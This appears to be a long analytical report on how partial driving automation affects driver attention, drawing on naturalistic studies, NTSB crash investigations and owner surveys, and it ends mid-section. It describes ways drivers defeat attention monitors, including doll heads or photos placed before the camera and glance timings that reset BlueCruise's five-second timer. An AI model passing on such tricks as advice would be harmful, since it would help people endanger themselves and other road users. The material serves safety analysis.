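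The public evidence from 2026 consists mostly of extreme cases. In September, the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal officials to act after NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners have put doll heads and photographs of themselves in front of the lens. Videos that people choose to post cannot show how common sleeping at the wheel is or whether Tesla's changes have made it rarer, but they suggest that some drivers can still get past the reminders for long enough to fall asleep.

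Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects drowsiness. A tired driver who follows this advice lets the car steer and control its speed but still has to do the monitoring, which is the part of driving that sleepiness makes hardest.

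## Does the automation cause the change, and would a single test drive reveal it?

Drivers tend to switch partial automation on where the road is easy, and people look away more on easy roads even when driving manually. A comparison of assisted and manual driving can therefore show a difference that the automation did not cause. Suppose a driver spends ten hours on easy highway and ten hours in heavy traffic or roadworks, and looks away 20% of the time on the easy stretches and 10% on the demanding ones, whether or not the automation is on.

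| Road | Automation on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Easy highway | 8 hours, looking away 20% of the time | 2 hours, looking away 20% of the time |
| Demanding road | 2 hours, looking away 10% of the time | 8 hours, looking away 10% of the time |
| Both together | 10 hours, looking away 18% of the time | 10 hours, looking away 12% of the time |

The driver seems to look away 50% more with the automation on, even though switching it on doesn't change how much they look away. Researchers can match assisted and manual periods by speed or time of day, as the Virginia teams did, but they can only match on factors they have recorded. Some drivers may switch the automation on because they are tired or want to answer a message, and a camera cannot record that reason.

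One solution is for the researchers to decide when drivers may use the automation, as a University of Utah team did in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole project, which combined six to eight weeks of filmed commuting with regular questionnaires and a controlled drive before and after. Cooper and colleagues analyzed the commutes.

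### A weekly day without automation

The 30 volunteers, 18 men and 12 women aged 18 to 55, had never used partial automation. They all commuted for at least 20 minutes each way on an interstate highway around Salt Lake City. Eight borrowed a Tesla Model S to drive to work, six a Tesla Model 3, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. The researchers asked them to use the automation on the interstate as often as they felt comfortable doing so.

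On one randomly chosen day each week, the control day, the volunteers had to drive without the automation. The team told them the day before, and chose another day if the weather didn't resemble that of the week's other drives. Coders then analyzed the control day and one ordinary day with similar weather. This gave them 124 hours of driving with the automation on, about 37 hours in which drivers could have used it but chose to drive manually, and roughly 136 hours from the control days.

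Coders marked the start and end of five activities: listening to the radio, texting, phone calls, navigation and watching video. They also marked signs of fatigue, such as yawning or heavy eyelids, and fidgeting, which in this study included eating and reaching for objects. They covered the automation's indicator on their monitors with painter's tape and coded its state only on a second viewing, so that their expectations would not influence their observations. They could still have guessed the state sometimes, for example from hands resting in a driver's lap. At least two people coded 388 of the 670 videos.

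The coders did not count a quick check of a phone or smartwatch as a task. The researchers did not report how often or for how long drivers looked away from the road.

### The result depends on the baseline

Drivers had the automation on for more than 70% of their time on the interstate, and this share did not change significantly over the weeks. Use ranged from 25% to 99% among individual drivers. Average use was 73% in easy conditions but 61% when drivers faced at least two difficulties at once, such as slow traffic, bad weather or roadworks. Cooper and colleagues see this drop as a sign of functional vigilance. It shows that drivers took account of the conditions, but not that they would have noticed a hazard in time.

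| Share of time | Automation on | Control days | Manual by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Fidgeting | 6.9% | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Listening to the radio | 80.3% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| All visual-manual tasks | 11.9% | 10.9% | 8.8% |

Drivers showed more signs of fatigue, fidgeted more, and spent more time texting and listening to the radio when using the automation than when they chose to drive manually. A purely naturalistic study would have had only this comparison. When automation use was compared with control days, only radio listening was significantly more common, which Cooper and colleagues do not consider a serious safety concern. They conclude that drivers tended to use the automation in undemanding conditions, when they were already at risk of fatigue, and that the automation did not make them tired.

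With only 30 drivers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Based on the published test statistics, visual-manual tasks could have taken up anywhere from 1.7 percentage points less time with the automation on than on control days to 3.7 points more, which would be an increase of about a third. For signs of fatigue, the interval runs from 0.3 points less to 1.7 points more, which would more than double the control-day figure.

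### Comparing whole days

The control day only partly removes the selection problem. On that day, people drive the whole commute manually, including the difficult stretches where they would normally leave the automation off. The driver in the invented example would look away 15% of the time on a control day and 18% with the automation on, so half of the false difference would remain. It disappears only if researchers compare the whole control day with a whole ordinary day, when this driver also averages 15%.

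Cooper and colleagues did not report such a comparison, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. On the ordinary days they coded, the automation was on for 77% of the time. If automated and manual driving are weighted accordingly, drivers spent about 11.2% of an ordinary day's commute on visual-manual tasks, compared with 10.9% on control days. For texting, the figures are about 4.3% and 3.8%. Having the automation available therefore seems to have added little to the total time drivers spent on these tasks.

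Texting was 68% more common with the automation on than when drivers chose to drive manually, and demanding roads explain only part of that gap. Suppose that a third of the driving took place in the most demanding conditions and that drivers texted only in easy ones. Given how often they used the automation in each, texting would then be about 23% more common with it on.

Some of the remaining gap may come from moments that coders did not class as demanding, such as merging or preparing to exit. Drivers may also have put off texting until the car was steering, as the Washington borrowers seem to have done. That would move texting into the automated periods without changing the day's total. The wait would have been short, because drivers who switched the automation off turned it back on after an average of about two to seven minutes, depending on the week.

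### More tasks each week, with or without automation

Visual-manual tasks took up 5.1% of the time in the first week, 9.5% in the second and 13.9% from the eighth week on. Texting rose from 0.4% to 4.4% between the first and second weeks, then stayed between about 3% and 5%. Cooper and colleagues point out that the very low rate in the first week could explain the whole upward trend in texting. But visual-manual tasks as a whole were more common in most later weeks than in the second.

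These increases did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. The published table gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference across all tasks combined, which would normally count as significant. But the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.31, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that people were getting used to multitasking in these particular cars, with or without automation. The weekly control day in the Volvo trials cannot separate that explanation from an effect of the automation. All the volunteers could use the automation on the other workdays, so a habit they formed while the car was steering could have carried over to the control day. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a second group who borrowed the same cars and never used the automation.

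Attention reminders also became more frequent, as they did for the Tesla borrowers, but the increase was uneven. The rate rose from 0.21 per minute in the first week to 0.37 in the fifth, then fell to 0.20 in the seventh. By the seventh week, coders had recordings from only 17 people, so the later figures partly reflect who was still in the study. Tesla drivers also had extra weight in these rates, because coders usually counted a Tesla reminder twice, once for the text and again when the light began to flash.

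Cooper and colleagues interpret the increase as more relaxed monitoring. They also see it as a sign that drivers had moved past the novelty phase proposed by Dunn and colleagues and were testing the system's limits. The number of reminders alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What only the second controlled drive revealed

The volunteers took part in two controlled sessions of about five hours, one before and one after the weeks of commuting. In each session, they drove on two highways with the automation on and off while a researcher sat in the car. One was Interstate 15, which is straight and busy, with five lanes in each direction. The other was a stretch of Interstate 80 that winds through mountains and has two or three lanes in each direction.

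McDonnell and colleagues, who wrote the report's chapter on these drives, measured mental workload with a reaction test. A device on the driver's forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button worn on one finger against the steering wheel. The test relies on people responding more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. Drivers took an average of 354 milliseconds to respond in the parked car and 450 while driving.

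| Mean response time | First session | After 6 to 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight highway, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight highway, automation on | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Mountain highway, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Mountain highway, automation on | 483 ms | 479 ms |

In the first session, drivers responded to the vibrations 45 milliseconds more slowly with the automation on than without it on the straight highway, and 48 milliseconds more slowly on the mountain highway. They also missed slightly more of them. According to McDonnell and colleagues, this suggests that the new users paid more attention to driving when the automation was on. If the study had ended there, its main finding would have been that automation makes drivers more attentive.

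After six to eight weeks, the gap had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the straight highway but was still 45 on the mountain highway. The researchers describe this as a decrease in attention under automation on the easier road. But even in the second session, drivers responded more slowly with the automation on than without it. By this measure, drivers on the straight highway had lost more than half of their initial extra attention but were no less attentive than in manual driving.

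The change on the straight highway is less certain than it looks, because the roughly 59,000 responses came from only 30 people and the statistical model assumed that automation slowed them all by the same amount. If the change in the gap varied between drivers with a standard deviation of, say, 80 milliseconds, an average change of 25 milliseconds could easily be due to chance.

Slow responses may mean that a driver's mind has wandered rather than that driving is taking up more attention. Vasta and Biondi note that in 2018 Biondi and colleagues interpreted poorer detection during partial automation as a sign of lower workload rather than higher. There may also be a simpler cause, because drivers had to press the button against the wheel, which takes a moment longer for someone holding the wheel loosely or not at all. They could then have become faster by learning where to keep their finger.

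The researchers also recorded brain activity with three electrodes on the scalp. Theta waves at the front of the head become stronger with mental effort, and alpha waves farther back become stronger when people are less engaged with what they see. Neither differed significantly between automated and manual driving, or between the sessions.

These measures may have been too coarse to detect a small change. Alpha waves were about four times as strong when people closed their eyes in the parked car as when they were driving. Theta waves were about 50% stronger during driving than during the reaction test in the parked car. But theta waves did not differ between the winding mountain road and the straight highway, although response times did.

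### What other single drives can show

Earlier Utah experiments tested only people who were new to the technology. In *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), volunteers drove with and without automation but were not allowed to use their phones or do anything else distracting. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, called the results promising because drivers kept their attention on the road, but cautioned that these drivers were fairly new users with ample training.

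Lohani and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, tested new users with a research assistant in the passenger seat and warned that experienced drivers might respond differently. A test drive with phones banned can show how demanding a beginner finds supervising the automation, but not how often that person would pick up a phone when alone.

Questionnaires suggest that drivers' behavior changes once they take the car home. In an earlier study that Strayer and colleagues used for comparison, people who made a single freeway drive with a Tesla's automation did not report paying less attention or doing more unrelated things while it was on. In Strayer and colleagues' own study, 29 volunteers answered the final survey after six to eight weeks of commuting. Of these, 69% said their minds tended to wander when the automation was on, and 62% said it let them do more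 things unrelated to driving.

Of the 30 volunteers, 20 completed all four of the regular surveys. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that, with the automation on, they did more things unrelated to driving rose from 2.60 to 3.25. Their average agreement that they let their thoughts wander was 3.30 at both the start and the end. These answers suggest that mind-wandering began soon after they took the cars home and did not increase, although the report's summary says drivers became increasingly comfortable with it. They also said they became slightly more focused on the road, which is hard to reconcile with doing more things unrelated to driving.

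A single drive can reveal changes in glances if researchers measure them. Vasta and Biondi summarize a 2024 experiment in which Biondi and Jajo had 30 people drive on real roads for 80 minutes. With the automation on, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and took longer looks at the touchscreen, but they did no differently on a reaction test. In another experiment, from 2023, 71 people drove for 160 minutes. Their response times did not differ overall, but increased faster over the drive when the automation was on. An hour of driving may therefore be too short to reveal some effects.

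### Why other studies found more distraction

Much of the apparent conflict with the Virginia studies comes from the baseline. Driving with the system available but off in the Virginia studies corresponds to driving manually by choice in Utah. On that comparison, the Utah drivers also did more secondary tasks with the automation on. The Virginia researchers matched some of their driving periods more closely, but neither team could match drivers' reasons for leaving the automation off.

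The studies that found longer glances do not necessarily conflict with the Utah results, because the Utah team recorded how long tasks lasted, not where drivers looked. A driver might spend two minutes on a message either way, but look down for one second at a time in manual driving and two seconds at a time with the automation on. This fits the Mercedes data, in which drivers' glances at the touchscreen were longer when the car was steering. Without glance data, the Utah finding about radio listening is also weak evidence about the danger of the other tasks.

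The instruction to use the automation whenever comfortable probably raised its use, and may have led people to switch it on where they would otherwise have driven manually. But Gaspar and Carney gave their Tesla commuters much the same instruction and still found longer glances. The cars are not an obvious explanation either, since nearly half of the Utah volunteers drove Teslas and most of the others drove Volvos or Nissans that also required hands on the wheel. The numbers are too small to compare the models, and differences between them would have made a modest effect harder to detect.

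Control days may also have differed from ordinary manual driving. Drivers knew about them the evening before and could have planned around them, for example by sending messages before they left. They also fidgeted most on those days, perhaps because they were bored or missed the automation. The researchers excluded 26 of the 317 control-day videos because the driver used the automation anyway. If the drivers who forgot or misunderstood the rule were the ones who relied on the automation most, excluding those videos would make the control days less representative.

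Sample size matters most for texting and other visual-manual tasks. The Utah results are consistent with anything from a slight decrease in these tasks to an increase of about a third. The small average increase on real roads in Vasta and Biondi's review would fit easily within that range.

### Experienced and new users in the same experiment

Another way to study experience is to compare regular users of automation with beginners on the same road. Vasta and Biondi summarize three such experiments. In 2016, Naujoks and colleagues had 32 people drive for about an hour with and without partial automation. Across the whole group, drivers did no more manual secondary tasks with the automation on than with it off. But those who had used such systems before did more with it on, so a test with beginners alone would probably have missed the difference.

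Solís-Marcos and colleagues found something similar in 2018 with 23 drivers, 21 of them men. With the automation on, drivers looked longer and more often at the dashboard and at an extra task the researchers gave them. Experienced users spent more time looking at that task and at a tablet. They did not report a different overall workload with the automation on, so asking them how demanding the drive felt would not have revealed the change.

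Stapel and colleagues tested 16 people in 2019, on drives totaling about three hours. Experienced users felt that supervising the automation was less work than driving manually, while beginners felt no difference. But drivers responded more slowly on the reaction test with the automation on, as they did in Utah. If slower responses do mean that more attention is going to the road, experienced users may underestimate the effort of supervising. If they instead mean that attention has drifted, these users may feel relaxed because they are supervising less.

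None of these experiments shows that experience caused the difference, because the experienced users and the beginners were different people, as were the owners and borrowers around Washington. The Utah sessions avoid that problem because the same people drove before and after their weeks of practice. But both times they had a researcher beside them and electrodes on their heads, so neither drive could show what they did when they were alone.

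## What changes when drivers may let go of the wheel and a camera watches them?

A steering sensor can detect force on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. On the trip that ended in a Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. In their hands-free modes, Super Cruise and BlueCruise instead rely on a camera pointed at the driver's face. The camera gives a closer measure of attention, but the driver no longer has to keep a hand on the wheel, and these two changes could have opposite effects on safety.

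### How a camera judges attention

The camera sits on or near the steering column. In the 2018 Cadillacs that MIT studied, Super Cruise used the direction of the driver's head to gauge attention. GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits* (2024) describes a camera and infrared lights that track both head and eye position. Tracking the eyes matters because a driver can look down at a phone while barely moving the head.

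BlueCruise also uses both. Its software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the center screen, a side window or the footwell, and counts only looks at the windshield as attentive. Its estimate of gaze direction can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windshield. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the five-second warning starts as a message there, and a sound follows three seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the sound comes at once.

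The NTSB compared the system in the two Fords that crashed with the criteria of Euro NCAP, a European program that rates the safety of new cars. These criteria are for a top rating, not a legal minimum.

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
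| Look ahead that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds in most cases | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under Ford's rule, a driver could alternate 4.9 seconds looking away with 0.2 seconds looking ahead indefinitely without an alert, and would have their eyes off the road 96% of the time. The European criteria are much stricter, but if a two-second look ahead clears the count completely, a driver who alternates 2.9 seconds away with 2 seconds ahead will never trigger a warning and will spend 59% of the time looking away.

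Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot work while the car steers itself.

### When Super Cruise stops steering

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied what drivers do when a hands-free system disengages on its own. Fourteen people from the Boston area each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 for a month in 2018 or 2019, after half an hour of instruction and an hour of practice on the road. They drove 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, and it disengaged on its own 265 times, about once every 21 miles. This happened 52 times to one driver and never to at least one other.

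The researchers analyzed the 187 disengagements in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89% of these, the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed. Most of the 265 disengagements happened in daylight on dry roads.

These drivers usually did not choose when the system disengaged, unlike owners who plan to take over from Autopilot, so the seconds before a disengagement are a better sample of how drivers ordinarily supervise the system. Some drivers did provoke a disengagement, for example by accelerating hard.

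In the ten seconds before Super Cruise disengaged, drivers had no hands on the wheel 78% of the time and both hands on it only 3% of the time. On average, 80% of their glances were to the road, 8% were down or to the center stack, and 6% were to the instruments. The median for glances to the road was higher, at 91%, because drivers looked away a lot in a minority of events, which pulled the average down.

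Once Super Cruise disengaged, the median fell to 0.69. Drivers mostly looked at the instruments instead, whose average share rose from 6% to 24%. Looks down or to the center stack fell to 3%, so drivers had not gone back to their phones. They were probably trying to find out what the car was still doing. Some of these looks may have been at the Super Cruise light bar in the steering wheel, because the coders put the wheel in the same category as the instruments.

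Just as drivers became responsible for steering at the disengagement, they began glancing back and forth, and their long looks at the road got much shorter. The 85th-percentile duration of a look at the road fell from 6.6 seconds before the disengagement to 1.8 seconds after it. Looks away from the road did not get longer.

Drivers' hands recovered much faster than their eyes. The share of drivers with a hand on the wheel had leveled off after 1.5 seconds, but the share of glances to the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds, in which time a car at 65 mph travels nearly 200 yards. The share of glances to the road stayed below its earlier level for the rest of the ten seconds that the researchers coded.

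Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand already on it. The difference is less dangerous than it looks because Super Cruise keeps centering the car until the driver steers. But these drivers were responding to a signal from the car. If the automation does not detect a hazard, it gives no signal, and drivers have to notice the hazard themselves before reaching for the wheel.

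### Checking before a lane change

Newer versions of Super Cruise can change lanes when the driver asks or on their own. Llaneras, Glaser and Glaser (2024), in *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes*, gave 12 drivers around Washington, D.C., a car with this feature for ten days. Of the 698 attempted lane changes, the car initiated 510.

Drivers checked a mirror or looked over their shoulder for nearly all completed lane changes, whether they or the car did the steering. The number and length of these checks did not differ significantly between automated and manual lane changes, and drivers kept checking as they gained experience. The study had 12 drivers, so it could have missed a modest difference. Llaneras and colleagues call for longer studies.

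The result is reassuring about drivers' attention around lane changes, when the need to look is obvious. It does not show how well they watch the road on the long stretches between lane changes, when a stopped car would be a surprise.

### San Antonio: short looks at the road

In February 2024, a Ford driver in San Antonio unexpectedly came upon a stopped Honda while using BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was driving to a charging station at night, in light traffic, at about 75 mph. He had bought the Ford new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. A police officer saw no signs of intoxication. The Honda was in plain view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had just steered around it.

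BlueCruise warned the Ford's driver twice about looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. He had to look back at the road to clear the second warning, when the Honda was less than 300 yards ahead. He soon looked at the center screen again. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each he looked ahead, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look ahead restarted the five-second timer.

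The NTSB's report gives inconsistent totals for the time he spent looking ahead. The glances listed here add up to one second, or a fifth of the time, but another passage puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, or less than a tenth. The one-second figure is more likely to be right, because the system recorded his gaze every 0.2 seconds, so three separate looks ahead should add up to at least 0.6 seconds.

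The NTSB also states that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This seems too high because it includes the whole look that led to the first warning. That look began at least five seconds before the warning and was mostly over when the last 30 seconds started. Without the earlier part, the recorded looks away add up to about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time he took to respond to the warnings.

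Laboratory experiments cited by the NTSB help explain why such short looks at the road were not enough. When half of the video clips contained a hazard, younger people needed about 0.25 seconds of video to judge correctly 80% of the time, and older people needed about 0.45 seconds. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people given a brief look missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet highway at night expects hazards to be rare. A stopped car is also harder to recognize than something that suddenly enters the lane, because the driver has to notice that the car looks bigger too quickly as they approach.

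Counting repeated looks, as Euro NCAP does, might not have prevented this crash. In the 21 seconds between the two warnings, the driver may well have looked ahead for two seconds, which would have restarted the count. He would then have reached ten seconds of looking away only shortly before the impact, or not at all. The three-second limit on a single look would have helped more directly by bringing the second warning at least two seconds earlier. But he might not have kept his eyes on the road afterward, since he had already gone back to the screen after two warnings.

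### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

In Philadelphia a week later, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stopped car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The system had warned the driver about looking away 26 seconds earlier. For the last five seconds before impact, it recorded her gaze as continuously on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, apparently a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

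NTSB investigators tested whether the system could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road. They seated a man in the same model of car, matched his position to the photograph and asked him to look at a phone held upright and then sideways. The system recorded both looks as directed at the windshield. When he put the phone away and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, the system correctly recorded a look at the instruments. The camera estimates the direction of the driver's gaze but cannot see an object that blocks the view beyond the wheel.

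The test shows that the weakness exists, but not that it caused the crash. The driver's phone records show no call or text message at the time, but they would not show the use of other apps, and the NTSB could not examine the phone itself. The man in the test was three inches taller than the driver, so his line of sight may have differed from hers.

The driver's alcohol use makes the crash even harder to interpret. A hospital blood test about three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, then added 0.01 to 0.025 grams for each hour since the crash. This gave 0.14 to 0.19 at impact, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, but investigators could not tell how recently.

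An intoxicated driver may look at a stopped car and respond too late even without a phone in the way. Speeding also left less time to respond, because the stopped car would have been in view for about five seconds at 71 mph, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. Another car had swerved out of the same lane shortly before and may have blocked the view for part of that time. The NTSB therefore attributes the driver's failure to respond to a combination of impairment, distraction and speeding. The San Antonio crash is better evidence of how experienced users supervise BlueCruise than the Philadelphia crash, which mainly shows that the camera system can rate a drunk driver as fully attentive.

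In both cars, the system had detected a long look away within the last half minute, so the NTSB (2026) overgeneralized when it announced that the monitoring was ineffective at detecting distraction. The system failed by accepting a brief look, or a look in the right direction, as a return to supervision. The problem is not limited to Ford, since IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other carmakers' systems.

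### Ford's position and the NTSB's recommendations

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond in conditions like these, citing the high speed, the darkness, the stationary vehicle and the movements of other cars nearby. If Ford is right, the driver was the only reliable safeguard in both crashes, which made it more important how well the system monitored the driver.

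The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked for alerts that combine signals, such as a sound and a visual message, from the start and are timed to minimize how long drivers look away.

Ford emphasizes clear communication in its description of BlueCruise. The display turns blue in hands-free mode, and the first message reminds the driver to stay alert. This may help people who are unsure what they must do while using the system. But the NTSB concluded that the driver in San Antonio understood BlueCruise and still relied on it too much, so a clearer message probably would not have changed what he did.

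### What owners say they do

Surveys can cover more people and more brands than video studies, but they record only what people are willing to report. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 owners in 2021. About a third used Super Cruise, a third Autopilot and a third ProPILOT Assist, a Nissan system that at the time required hands on the wheel. The table shows the share of owners who said they did each activity at least sometimes, or thought it was safe, with the automation on and off.

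| | Super Cruise: on / off | Autopilot: on / off | ProPILOT Assist: on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a phone | 49% / 14% | 44% / 18% | 19% / 10% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 44% / 19% | 22% / 10% |
| Keep both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 40% / 14% | 15% / 8% |
| Think texting is safe | 60% / 2% | 32% / 3% | 14% / 2% |

Fifty-three percent of the Super Cruise users said they were comfortable not watching the road while the car drove, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users. Nearly all of the Super Cruise users who said this were thinking of free-flowing highways.

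Drivers may not describe their own behavior accurately. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and the people who borrowed cars in the MIT study had both hands off the wheel most of the time, but only 44% of Super Cruise owners said they at least sometimes kept both hands off for more than a few seconds. If owners underreport something the car permits, they may also underreport texting.

The groups also differed in age and in how they were surveyed. About 61% of the Super Cruise owners were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Autopilot owners. The researchers interviewed 90% of the Super Cruise owners by phone but surveyed two-thirds of the Autopilot owners online, and people may admit different things to an interviewer than on a form.

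Reminders seemed to deter Super Cruise users least. Among people who had been doing something other than driving when a reminder appeared, 7% of Super Cruise users said they now did such things less often, compared with 34% of ProPILOT users and 36% of Autopilot users. This may be because drivers can meet a camera system's requirements by looking up now and then, without giving up the other activity.

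Reported behavior differed less when drivers had to intervene. About a quarter of Super Cruise users said the car had done something unexpected that forced them to take over. The last time this happened, 53% of them had a hand on the wheel, compared with about three-quarters of their ProPILOT and Autopilot counterparts. But only 10% had been doing something that took their eyes off the road, compared with 9% for ProPILOT and 16% for Autopilot. The Super Cruise figure of 10% represents about five people, so it is very uncertain.

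### Systems that let the driver steer too

Autopilot and ProPILOT both required hands on the wheel, but Autopilot users were much closer to Super Cruise users than to ProPILOT users in how willing they said they were to stop watching the road. Permission to let go of the wheel therefore cannot be the whole explanation. ProPILOT keeps working when the driver steers within the lane, whereas steering switches off Autopilot's lane centering and suspends Super Cruise's.

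IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a second survey, which helps separate the two features. It added BlueCruise, which allows both hands-free driving and shared steering. The 1,260 regular users surveyed watched videos from the driver's seat of a car like their own, with the automation on, and said what they would do.

On an empty road, owners of both types of system gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. Owners whose systems allow shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off when the car was passing a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line, and 48% less likely when the truck was weaving. They were also more willing to steer toward one side of the lane in every scenario.

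These differences are relative, so a drop of 40% could mean a fall from 50% of owners to 30%, or from 5% to 3%. They also describe intentions, and people watching a video of a weaving truck already know that something is wrong. Most owners in both groups believed that their system allowed shared steering, so a conscious understanding of the design probably doesn't explain the result. Drivers may instead get used to leaving the wheel alone if touching it means they have to switch the system back on.

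Shared steering does not guarantee attention either. The Fords in both fatal crashes allowed it, but neither driver steered in the last five seconds before the crash.

### Are hands-free drivers more or less attentive?

No study described here assigned the same drivers to both hands-free driving with a camera and hands-on driving without one, so this comparison draws on different cars, drivers and years. Drivers fairly clearly take their hands off the wheel more when they are allowed to. The MIT borrowers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time in the seconds before Super Cruise disengaged, while the Volvo borrowers, whose cars required hands on the wheel, never averaged more than about 6%. Letting go added about 0.6 seconds to the time drivers took to resume steering, and a car at 70 mph travels about 60 feet in those 0.6 seconds.

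The filmed evidence does not show that hands-free drivers pay less visual attention to the road than drivers who must hold the wheel. Cadillac drivers using Super Cruise directed 80% of their glances to the road ahead before the system disengaged. People who borrowed a Tesla Model 3 looked at the road, mirrors or windows 77% of the time before a first reminder to hold the wheel. The Tesla figure comes from moments when the car had sensed too little force on the wheel, so it may understate how attentive those drivers usually were. The Cadillac drivers were new to Super Cruise, and a month is too short to show what they would do after a year.

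A camera should be most effective at reducing the longest looks away from the road. Drivers can satisfy a steering sensor without looking up, but BlueCruise's camera would trigger an alert within seconds. A camera with a five-second limit does little to prevent shorter looks in quick succession, though, and owners' answers suggest that many hands-free users feel entitled to take them.

A camera system that counts repeated looks is therefore likely to supervise where drivers look better than a steering sensor. This doesn't show that letting go of the wheel is harmless, because a car can have the camera and still require hands on the wheel, as Ford's does in its other mode. Researchers could test the effect of letting go by having the same BlueCruise owners alternate modes each week on the same highways, with the same camera monitoring them in both.

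Ford already collects some of the data needed. In a limited number of randomly selected cars, one of its logging programs sends a record whenever the monitoring status changes, including whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether an alert is active. Counting alerts per 1,000 hands-free miles in each month of ownership would show whether drivers take long looks away more often as they gain experience, but not what they were looking at.

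Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) would be another useful test, because it monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera and also works on city streets, where hazards are more frequent and varied. No filmed studies of ordinary people using it seem to be public. Interviews with users of the earlier Beta version and videos of people asleep in moving Teslas show how inattentive some drivers become, but not how often a typical user looks away.

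## Did MIT's Autopilot study show that drivers stay vigilant?

The best-known evidence that Autopilot drivers stay attentive is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which Lex Fridman and other MIT researchers released in April 2019. They studied thousands of difficult situations in which Autopilot was switched off, and found none in which the driver responded too late. This suggests the owners dealt well with the problems they noticed, but it is much weaker evidence that they noticed every problem. The study was also too small to show that Autopilot was safe.

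### What the researchers counted

The researchers tested what they called "functional vigilance." According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the paper defines this as the ability to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to drive manually and when to let the automation drive under supervision. A driver can therefore look away on an empty highway and still be functionally vigilant, as long as they look up before something needs a response.

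The data came from 21 Teslas in MIT's long-running filming program. A thread on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, *FSD email from Tesla (April 5, 2019)*, quotes the paper at length. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 112,427 of them (34.8%) with Autopilot on. Sixteen had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware and five had the second.

The recordings contained 26,638 periods of Autopilot use. The researchers excluded those that were hard to judge from video, including those at night. Annotators then decided whether each of the remaining 18,928 disengagements involved a "tricky situation," meaning a challenging scenario that could in theory lead to a crash. Examples included curves, other vehicles and driving too close to a wall beside the lane. Several people then judged whether the driver had responded to the critical signal in time, continuing until they agreed.

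Nearly half of the disengagements (46%) involved a tricky situation. The Slashdot reader Rei, in *MIT Study*, gave the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these numbers of cases:

| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before the situation developed | 90.6% | 7,870 |
| Responded quickly once it had | 4.5% | 390 |
| Other | 4.9% | 420 |
| Responded late or missed it | 0% | 0 |

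The abstract describes the driver as functionally vigilant in all cases, so the researchers evidently counted the "other" responses as adequate too. The conclusion depends on that decision. If one in ten of the "other" responses was actually late, drivers would have failed in about 1 of every 200 tricky situations instead of none.

### Why there are two totals

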